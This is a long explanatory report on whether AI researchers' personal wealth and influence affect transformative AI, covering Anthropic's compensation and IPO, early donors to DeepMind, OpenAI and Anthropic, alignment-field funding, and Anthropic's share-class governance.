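# Whether AI researchers' personal wealth and influence affect how transformative AI develops

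## What is the argument that AI researchers need money and influence?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other companies are trying to build it, and they pay the people who work on it extremely well. Some of these employees argue that advanced AI could go badly and that steering it takes money or an influential position, so anyone who cares about the outcome should try to gain one or the other. Critics think these employees are rationalizing their self-interest.

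The reasoning usually comes in fragments. Laid out in full, the resource argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The course of transformative AI is still open, so what people do now can change it.
2. Money or position is one of the things that can change it.
3. This particular person would use money or position well.
4. The good they would do with it outweighs the harm they do in getting it.
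5. So this person should seek money or position.

Someone can accept most of the premises and still reject the conclusion. Premise 1 is false if competition between companies has already fixed AI's path, and premise 2 is false if governments or the supply of chips decide everything. Premise 3 depends on character and competence, because a newly rich engineer might spend the money on houses or give it to a project that backfires. Premise 4 is awkward because AI researchers usually get rich by helping to build the technology whose dangers they want to reduce.

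Defenders answer premise 4 by appealing to counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with a person's action and what would have happened without it. If a researcher turns down a job, the company hires someone else, so the only harm that counts is the gap between what the researcher does and what the replacement would have done, which may be small. The same subtraction applies to the benefits, and leaving it out makes the researcher's effect look better than it is. Safety work that the replacement would have done equally well doesn't count in the researcher's favor. The researcher's effect comes only from what the two people would do differently with their hours, authority and money.

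### What researchers give as their reasons

The closest evidence to first-hand testimony comes from Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the AI scene in San Francisco. In June 2026, she described her interviews with researchers on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Sun spoke off the record with people from the leading AI companies, some friends and some strangers, for an hour each about what they expected from AI. Most had no idea what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old to do. The vast majority of the people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years. She said that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers, so she asked her interviewees why they were building it.

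More commonly, the researchers answered that they were hopeful. They believe that if AI goes right, it will cure diseases, make goods and services cheaper than ever and free people from demeaning work. Many also thought that somebody would build it regardless, so a worried company that quit the race would just leave the work to its rivals. That reasoning easily leads to the idea that a worried person does more good inside a company, making the product safer. Sun then voiced the thought that tends to come next: "in addition to that, I might as well get my bag", slang for making one's money.

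The phrase "in addition" separates two motives. Sun connects the wish to make AI go better with researchers' work, and the wish for money with their own futures. Young workers told her they feared joining a "permanent underclass", a half-joking name for people left with no economic leverage once machines do the work, and they saw a stake in a leading AI company as the way out. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026) lists this motive under "financial self-interest". The resource argument instead treats money as a means of making AI go better. Sun's account supports the argument about position fairly well, but on money it mostly shows people trying to protect their own futures.

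Two of the reasons are also in tension. "Somebody will build it anyway" makes joining look harmless, but a strong form of it would undermine premise 1, because there is no point in buying influence over a future that nobody can change. The consistent position, which some researchers do seem to hold, is that AI will arrive regardless but people can still affect what it is like.

All of this is secondhand testimony. Sun gives no counts, she chose whom to talk to, and people explaining their own careers tend to start with the reason that sounds better. Her evidence about what people did is also anecdotal, though harder to dismiss as talk. A friend of hers, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI labs and had shaped their dissertations to that end. Independent writers and policy advocates Sun knew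 had also left their roles for the labs.

Anthropic's leaders appear to worry about the same thing. According to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), the company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous workplace forum that they had admitted it would not be a happy day. The question is sensible, but candidates pay for coaching before these interviews, and they give up nothing by answering.

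### Three claims that people run together

Much of the quarrel over the resource argument is really a quarrel over three different claims.

The weakest claim is that wealth affects AI's development at all. We can settle this by finding a case where money arrived and asking what would have happened without it. In Sun's example, DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, was running out of cash in its early days because venture capitalists would not back scientists with no product and no business plan. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund put in millions because he believed that human-level AI was possible. If nobody else would have funded DeepMind, his conviction changed the history of the field, but it is hard to find out whether anybody else would have.

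A much narrower claim is that a particular individual needs wealth. Nosek's bet doesn't support this claim for an engineer with a few million dollars in stock. The claim depends on whether good projects lack funds, whether another donor would have stepped in, and whether the same person could do as much through expertise or a post in government. Some of the evidence on these questions weighs against the argument. Sun expects billions in new philanthropic money for AI issues, and, as 80000_Hours summarise her view, there are already too few credible organisations for the money donors want to spend. She also thinks more politicians are looking for ideas than there are good ideas to give them. If she is right, competent people are scarcer than money, and another good adviser would add more than another donor. That could change quickly if AI shares crashed.

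Another claim in the argument is that it is right for AI researchers to seek wealth. Even if donations shape AI and a researcher would give unusually well, she could still do wrong by speeding up a dangerous technology to earn the money. Whether she does wrong depends on the size of the harm, the quality of her other options, and how far anyone should trust her own verdict. She has a conflict of interest because she stands to gain personally from a judgement she is supposed to make impartially.

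### How the pay works, and how large it has become

Fore found Anthropic advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026. Most pay beyond salary is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company, commonly in the form of stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share. Both vest, meaning the employee comes to own them over time, and an employee who leaves early normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested.

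In *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates from the company's updated prospectus that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing, says that $1.1 billion of that was equity. Packages for the most sought-after researchers are far larger. Sun mentions $100-million packages for researchers whom companies poach from one another. Kabir notes that Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and that the researcher left in September 2026 after one year.

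On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that employees held options on about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units for another 1.03 billion. At the offer price, those awards come to $232.5 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

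The average of $44 million across 5,300 people overstates what most of them have. The restricted stock units, about $85 billion of the total, had not yet vested. Employees must also pay an average of $2.91 per share to exercise their options, about $5.2 billion in total, and then they owe tax. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives CNBC's lower figure for the $100-million group, at least 400. If at most about half the staff have more than $10 million, the typical fortune is much closer to $10 million than to $44 million. The seven co-founders have about $20 billion each and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

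Most of these fortunes came from growth in the share price. An employee with 100,000 options at the average price of $2.91 would gain about $8 million before tax at the offer price. The date someone joined therefore matters much more than their salary, and a person who takes the same job today shouldn't expect the same result.

Shares can't fund anything until the holder sells them or gives them away. Before the listing, some staff sold part of their holdings privately to investors, according to the news report *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. After a listing, a lock-up agreement usually stops insiders from selling everything at once. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder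 directors could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, but it is unknown how many were sold. The co-founders realized nearly $2 billion from the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026).

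The value of employees' remaining holdings rises and falls with the market. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, which cut the value of their awards by about $25 billion.

Many employees plan to use the money to buy and furnish family homes and to support relatives, and some are looking into donations worth millions, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026). Premise 3 concerns only the money that goes towards making AI go better, which for many employees may be little or none of it.

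### How wealth or position might act on AI

Money and influence can affect AI development in five main ways. An employee can donate to research or advocacy groups, often through a donor-advised fund, an account where a donor irrevocably places assets for charity and later recommends grants. An investor can keep a company from failing, as Nosek did, or help start a rival with different priorities. A shareholder can vote, and a director can help hire or fire the chief executive, but voting power need not match wealth. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share with no economic rights gives the founders' company 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A rich person can spend on politics, for example through a super PAC, a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A person with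 authority at work can decide what a company builds and whom it sells to. Sun thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did this when he refused to let the company's Mythos model be used for mass surveillance.

Researchers don't need wealth to have authority at work, so wanting influence isn't by itself a reason to seek money. A researcher may have more say over AI through everyday work than through years of donations.

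Donations have raised the highest hopes of any route since Anthropic's listing. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. It also cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the same reporters that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he sees reasons to expect more urgency from this generation. Many Anthropic employees could not give away most of their shares before spring 2027.

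### The two main objections

Critics say that the argument is self-interested and that no evidence could refute it, because a researcher can credit the money if AI goes well and say that good people needed more of it if AI goes badly. This leaves open what result would persuade such a researcher to stop accumulating wealth, and whether someone with $10 million in company stock could recognise that result.

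The other objection is that many of these researchers say they are building a post-scarcity future, in which most goods are so abundant that access to them no longer depends on income, yet they work hard to secure a fortune before it arrives. Will money still buy anything that matters after transformative AI? If not, is there enough time to use it before then?

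## Have wealthy donors and investors changed how AI companies developed?

Since about 2010, a handful of rich people have funded AI companies, in several cases because they feared the technology. We know roughly what most of them paid, wanted and got, so the effects of their money so far are easier to check than what money will buy after transformative AI. In each case, it matters whether the company would have found the money elsewhere and whether the donor's wishes still counted once commercial funding arrived.

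### DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

Early DeepMind is the best candidate for an AI company saved by a small investment. Co-founder Demis Hassabis began pitching investors in 2010 and later recalled that finding the first money was "very hard", according to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026). This source is an angel investor's blog post about a famous missed deal, so it is weak evidence of how close DeepMind came to failing. But it fits Sun's account of Luke Nosek's investment, so DeepMind probably had few other potential funders.

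Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, became involved a little later. In March 2009 he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and came to believe that AI could threaten humanity. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he went on to invest more than $100 million in more than 100 startups and sat on DeepMind's board. He said his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care". He provided less of DeepMind's funding than people often suppose. Replying to a forum post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

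Tallinn's money displaces money from investors who care less about safety only when investors want more shares than the company wants to sell. The company then raises the same amount with different owners, which helps only if owners can influence its decisions. If the round isn't full, his money adds to the total, and the company he worries about can grow faster. An investment can also partly displace other money and partly add to the total.

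A one percent stake doesn't give an investor much say, and Google bought DeepMind outright in 2014. Tallinn still respects Hassabis, but he told the physicist Steve Hsu on Hsu's podcast in 2026 that he was pretty sure a lot of Hassabis's effort now goes into navigating Google's internal politics. The early backers probably helped DeepMind get started, but Google is one of the richest companies in the world and would have done AI research without them.

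### Elon Musk and OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, now its president, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless, and promised to provide whatever others didn't. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his early contributions at $38 million. By either figure, he gave at most a third of the donations and less than a twentieth of the $1 billion announced. The money came with a board seat and the title of co-chair, but no shares, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell.

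Donations were enough to fund OpenAI for a while. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a July 2017 email in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 to 5,000 of the graphics chips used to train AI models. He estimated that the equipment would cost no more than $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. A rich donor could pay that without much trouble. But Sutskever also thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, might take nearly $10 billion of hardware. By that summer, Musk and the other leaders agreed that they needed a for-profit company.

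They fell out over who would control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to be chief executive, with most of the shares and initial control of the board, and he withheld his funding during the negotiations. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries and operating costs. Musk left the board in February 2018, saying OpenAI had no chance of success. That month, OpenAI (2018) announced several new donors and a larger contribution from Hoffman. The announcement lists Tallinn among the donors, though Semafor reports that he never put money into OpenAI.

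The nearest thing to an experiment in the history of these companies came when Musk, a major donor to OpenAI, stopped paying and another donor stepped in. This shows that his money was replaceable in 2017, when OpenAI already had a staff and some results. It is much weaker evidence about 2015, when his name and the promised billion may have persuaded researchers to turn down better-paid jobs.

OpenAI was fighting Musk in court when it published these emails, and it chose which ones to publish. Musk's side argued that he had insisted any new company must support the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* replies with notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a corporation. The notes give some support to both sides, because they show that Musk wanted a company and that he wanted it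 to have a charitable purpose, or at least to appear to have one.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, more than 200 times what Musk had given in total. Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman removed from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

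The case was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that OpenAI argued for an early start to that period, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the cap on profits. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure. Musk said he would appeal.

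The trial didn't settle whether a donor can hold an AI company to its founding promises, but it showed that a donor who waits to see how things turn out can lose the chance to have a court decide. Musk got one thing he had wanted, a serious rival to Google, but he didn't get to control it. In 2023 he started a competing company, xAI.

### The $30 million board seat

Open Philanthropy made a more deliberate attempt to gain influence. It was a grantmaker that mostly gave away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, for which it received no shares. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the company's safety and governance work.

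Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) argues that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over it than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It concludes that being close to OpenAI was worth more than the research the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, along with analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

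If the partnership was the purpose of the grant, $30 million may have been a high price. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) thought so in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy had $30 million to spend on AI and nobody else who could absorb it. Hoffman replied that he could believe this only if he disbelieved the grant's write-up. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant remembered Altman as relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. He would have loved to have them, but "no worries if not". If that is right, Open Philanthropy might have been able to get the seat for less.

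Critics of the grant worry more that it helped build a company they now consider dangerous. A commenter in that discussion, who had read some of the communications from the time and debriefed Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round and created the for-profit sooner, or that the other donors would have given more.

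Another participant objected that frontier research is a gamble, so more money buys more attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a giant investor. With *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If OpenAI received about $135 million in donations, including the grant, its chance would have been 74%. Without the grant, it would have had $105 million and a 65% chance. The cost and odds per attempt are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that nobody else would have replaced the money. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI lab, thought the gambling analogy was bad because Vicarious's investors had kept funding it on the basis of a good story and smaller milestones. The grant probably made some difference without being essential.

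It is harder to say whether the board seat changed OpenAI's conduct. Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The best available answer comes from a commenter who said that Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that influence on a board is hard to establish. Karnofsky's personal ties also make the seat's effect harder to judge. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, he already shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, so people at OpenAI would have listened to him to some extent even without the grant.

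Those ties also led Karnofsky to leave OpenAI's board. He cited a potential conflict of interest after Daniela Amodei helped launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, took his place and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner then left the board. Later boards seem to have had no obligation to reserve a seat for Open Philanthropy.

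In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky later described the seat as a way to help with governance "at a crucial early time". He also acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. The donor's wishes mostly did not outlast the arrival of commercial money. Open Philanthropy had a vote for several years but had lost it by the time OpenAI was rich.

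### Anthropic's first investors

Jaan Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei and his colleagues as soon as they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In 2021 he led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in total. According to Semafor, he had mixed feelings. He liked having a company that focused on safety, but he also saw "proliferation", because another competitor could make every company move faster. Instead of taking a board seat, he pushed for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024.

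By spring 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. A nonprofit he had co-founded had issued an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier AI research, and Anthropic had not signed it. The company said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, and believed it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he doubted that even a careful company should be doing this work.

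In 2026, Hsu asked him whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of its Mythos model. "Not directly", he answered. He explained that each stakeholder had less say as the company grew, and that someone who lives outside San Francisco struggles even to follow what is going on. He was an early investor who had led the first funding round, knew the founders and shared many of their fears, but he didn't think he had played much of a part in the delay, which he had badly wanted.

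FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, invested much more. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. In 2022 his companies paid about $500 million for non-voting shares amounting to roughly 8% of Anthropic. That was most of a $580 million funding round, so of these investments, it is the most likely to have changed how fast a company grew. But Google invested $300 million soon afterwards, which suggests that Anthropic could have raised much of the money from ordinary technology companies if it had waited a little.

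FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested, and the bankrupt exchange's administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. The largest buyer in the first sale was an investment firm with ties to Abu Dhabi's government. This is a problem for anyone who invests in an AI company to displace investors who don't care about AI's risks, because an investor who does care can die, go bankrupt or want the cash, and the shares then pass to whoever pays the most.

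Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic, contributing part of the $124 million round that Tallinn led. In 2025 they transferred their stake to a nonprofit, which they did not name, so that they would not profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson's comments reported by AsiaOne. The transfer removes the simplest conflict of interest, since the couple no longer get richer when Anthropic's shares rise. Some conflict remains because the nonprofit can give away more when Anthropic does well, and Moskovitz and Tuna also fund many of the groups that study AI companies' safety.

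Anthropic would probably have found funding without its early backers, because its founders had helped to build OpenAI's language models and investors tend to like that sort of record. But in 2021 it might not have found funding that left the founders in charge. Founders who can choose between investors can bargain for control, and Anthropic's founders still hold a narrow majority of the general shareholder vote. The funding has since become thoroughly commercial. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the largest private investors, citing Bloomberg. The early backers got a company run by people who took the risks seriously, but they did not get the power to stop it.

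### Paying for a field

The evidence that donors changed things is stronger outside the companies. Moskovitz and Tuna launched a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away their Facebook money, and Open Philanthropy became the organization that decided where it should go. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI news outlet, it wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures and attract other donors, so it set up funds for particular causes that outsiders can join. It seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, which Transformer discloses in its articles.

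Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, most of it to causes other than AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* counts more than $205 million since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI". If the count runs to the end of 2025, that is about $100 million a year. Coefficient acknowledges providing "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" but doesn't give a percentage. Tallinn told Hsu that all spending on AI safety was very unlikely to exceed $1 billion a year, so Coefficient would account for at least a tenth. His figure seems to include work inside the companies, so Coefficient's share of donor-funded work must be a good deal higher.

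The money paid for research training, computing power and policy work. One grant of $709,567 extended MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Applications to MATS have since grown about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Another grant gave Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley about $2.6 million to buy computing power. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, received a gift of $2.5 million for its president to spend on emerging technology as he saw fit. Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies.

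Wealthy donors seem to have made more difference to alignment research than to AI companies, because few others would have funded the research. Microsoft and Google were never going to fund independent research into whether AI might escape human control on anything like the scale at which they funded AI. Transformer reports that federal funding agencies have little interest in alignment research, and David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Donors become easier to replace as a subject becomes popular, and alignment is now very popular with computer science students. A million dollars for an alignment group in 2016 therefore probably changed more than the same amount would today.

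When a field has one main funder, its research can come to reflect that funder's opinions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes this complaint about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. He considers the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Other researchers complain that newcomers to the subject rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

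Friendships make this worse. Transformer describes a world in which funders, safety researchers and company employees share offices and houses, and sometimes sleep together. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has hired people from the leading companies and from Coefficient, though it is clearly aware of the problem, since it refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier development, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal is poor evidence of that motive, since grantmakers turn people down for many reasons. But Coefficient's grants are also roughly what we would expect if it did favor research that leaves Anthropic free to keep building.

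Open Philanthropy saw a version of this danger early on, warning in a footnote to its OpenAI grant that a group which gets most of its money from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder. The funder must then either give guidance that nobody else balances or leave the group with almost no accountability. The same document says that Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding but less comfortable with its share of other AI grantees' funding, which means it had the least influence over the organization it thought most important.

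Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a single funder may still support people it disagrees with. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years to Yudkowsky's institute. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had given the institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda. This counts in Open Philanthropy's favor, though OpenAI got eight times the amount of the 2017 grant, also over three years. A close community also works fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, points out that even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

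In October 2025, Coefficient itself urged other donors to enter the field, to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". This would help only if the new donors decided for themselves what to fund, and donors who are busy at AI companies may find it easier to give their money to Coefficient. For many years, the alternative to a dominant funder was almost no funding. A narrow field was probably better than none, but that doesn't justify keeping it narrow now that other donors are willing to fund it.

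Relying on a few donors also leaves nonprofits vulnerable if a donor's money runs out. When FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised grants to many nonprofits. Some never received the money, and others faced demands to return what they had received. Coefficient's funding comes from a sounder business than FTX, but it still depends heavily on one couple.

### What a few famous cases can show

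All of this evidence comes from three companies and a small circle of donors, several of whom knew each other. Tallinn invested in two of the companies, and Moskovitz's money reached two of them by different routes. The cases therefore overlap too much to treat as independent trials.

We also know about these cases because the companies succeeded. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could name only two organizations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that clearly combined top researchers, frontier work and the aim of building transformative AI. It thought Vicarious might be a third. Vicarious later turned to robotics, and hardly anyone now asks whether its investors changed the course of AI. If we count only the companies that succeeded, wealthy backers will look much more powerful than they were. We may also miss some of their influence, because a donor who quietly talked a founder out of starting a dangerous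 company would leave no public record of it.

There is also no control group, since nobody can rerun 2017 without the $30 million or find a second Anthropic that took only Google's money. The cases can still refute sweeping claims. OpenAI is a counterexample to the claim that a large donation and a board seat will keep a company faithful to the donor's aims, and early DeepMind and the first alignment groups make it hard to believe that donors' money never matters. But the cases can't provide an average effect, which an engineer with $10 million would need in order to know what to expect from giving it away. MATS might be able to estimate one for its own program by comparing the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just turned down.

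## What gives a researcher a say inside an AI company?

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round but didn't think he had done much to delay Mythos. People who work at an AI company are closer to its decisions than its investors are. Their say can come from voting shares, a formal office such as a board seat, a scarce skill they could take to a rival, or persuading colleagues or the public. Only the shares are a form of wealth, and at Anthropic even shares have little to do with who makes decisions.

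### Money and votes at Anthropic

In an ordinary company each share has one vote, so people who own more shares have more say. Anthropic separated voting power from ownership when it listed its shares. The table combines Anthropic's October 2026 filing with Lichtenberg's (2026) account of it in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class of stock | Who holds it | Economic value | Votes |
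|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
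| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Large investors such as Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Public investors can vote, but according to the filing, they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Helping to found the company didn't guarantee a part in the Class F share either. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the filing leaves Mann out of the voting group, although the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

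An engineer with $10 million of Anthropic stock at the offer price has about 120,000 of the company's roughly 17 billion shares, or about seven millionths of the total. Even ten times as many shares would carry too few votes to change anything. Anyone who wants to get rich at Anthropic in order to steer it would therefore have to use the money somewhere else.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The trustees therefore have the most power over the board, though they are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard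 physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trustees can't stop a model themselves. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They choose directors, who supervise Dario Amodei and the other managers. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. The founders helped pick the first trustees.

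A vacant seat can change who controls the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum writer loops (2026) described the board a few weeks before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others if he sided against them.

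Ordinary employees also have a small say. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' special stock would break ties on some issues. Mowshowitz reads this as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' vote comes with the job and has no monetary value, so a researcher doesn't need to be wealthy to have it.

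### What a founder could give away

Anthropic's seven founders each held about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.4% of the company, and have pledged to give most of this away. A founder keeps a part in the Class F share as long as she keeps at least 2% of the Class A shares she held at the IPO (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

If one founder gave away the other 98% of her shares, she would have 4.8 million left, worth about $400 million at the offer price instead of $20 billion. She would lose 98% of her Class A votes, which hardly matter, but keep the same say over how to cast the 50.1%. If all seven founders did this, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still decide most questions put to shareholders.

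No founder controls the Class F share alone. A founder would need to persuade three of the other six whether she had given away 98% of her wealth or kept it all. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board would then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

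Wealth and control were more closely tied two years earlier. In April 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, left Open Philanthropy to work on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Adam Scholl, a reader of the announcement, asked whether he was doing anything about his conflict of interest, such as selling equity. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, replied that his wife did not plan to sell all of it, partly because it had "important voting rights" and selling or donating all of it could affect how the company was governed.

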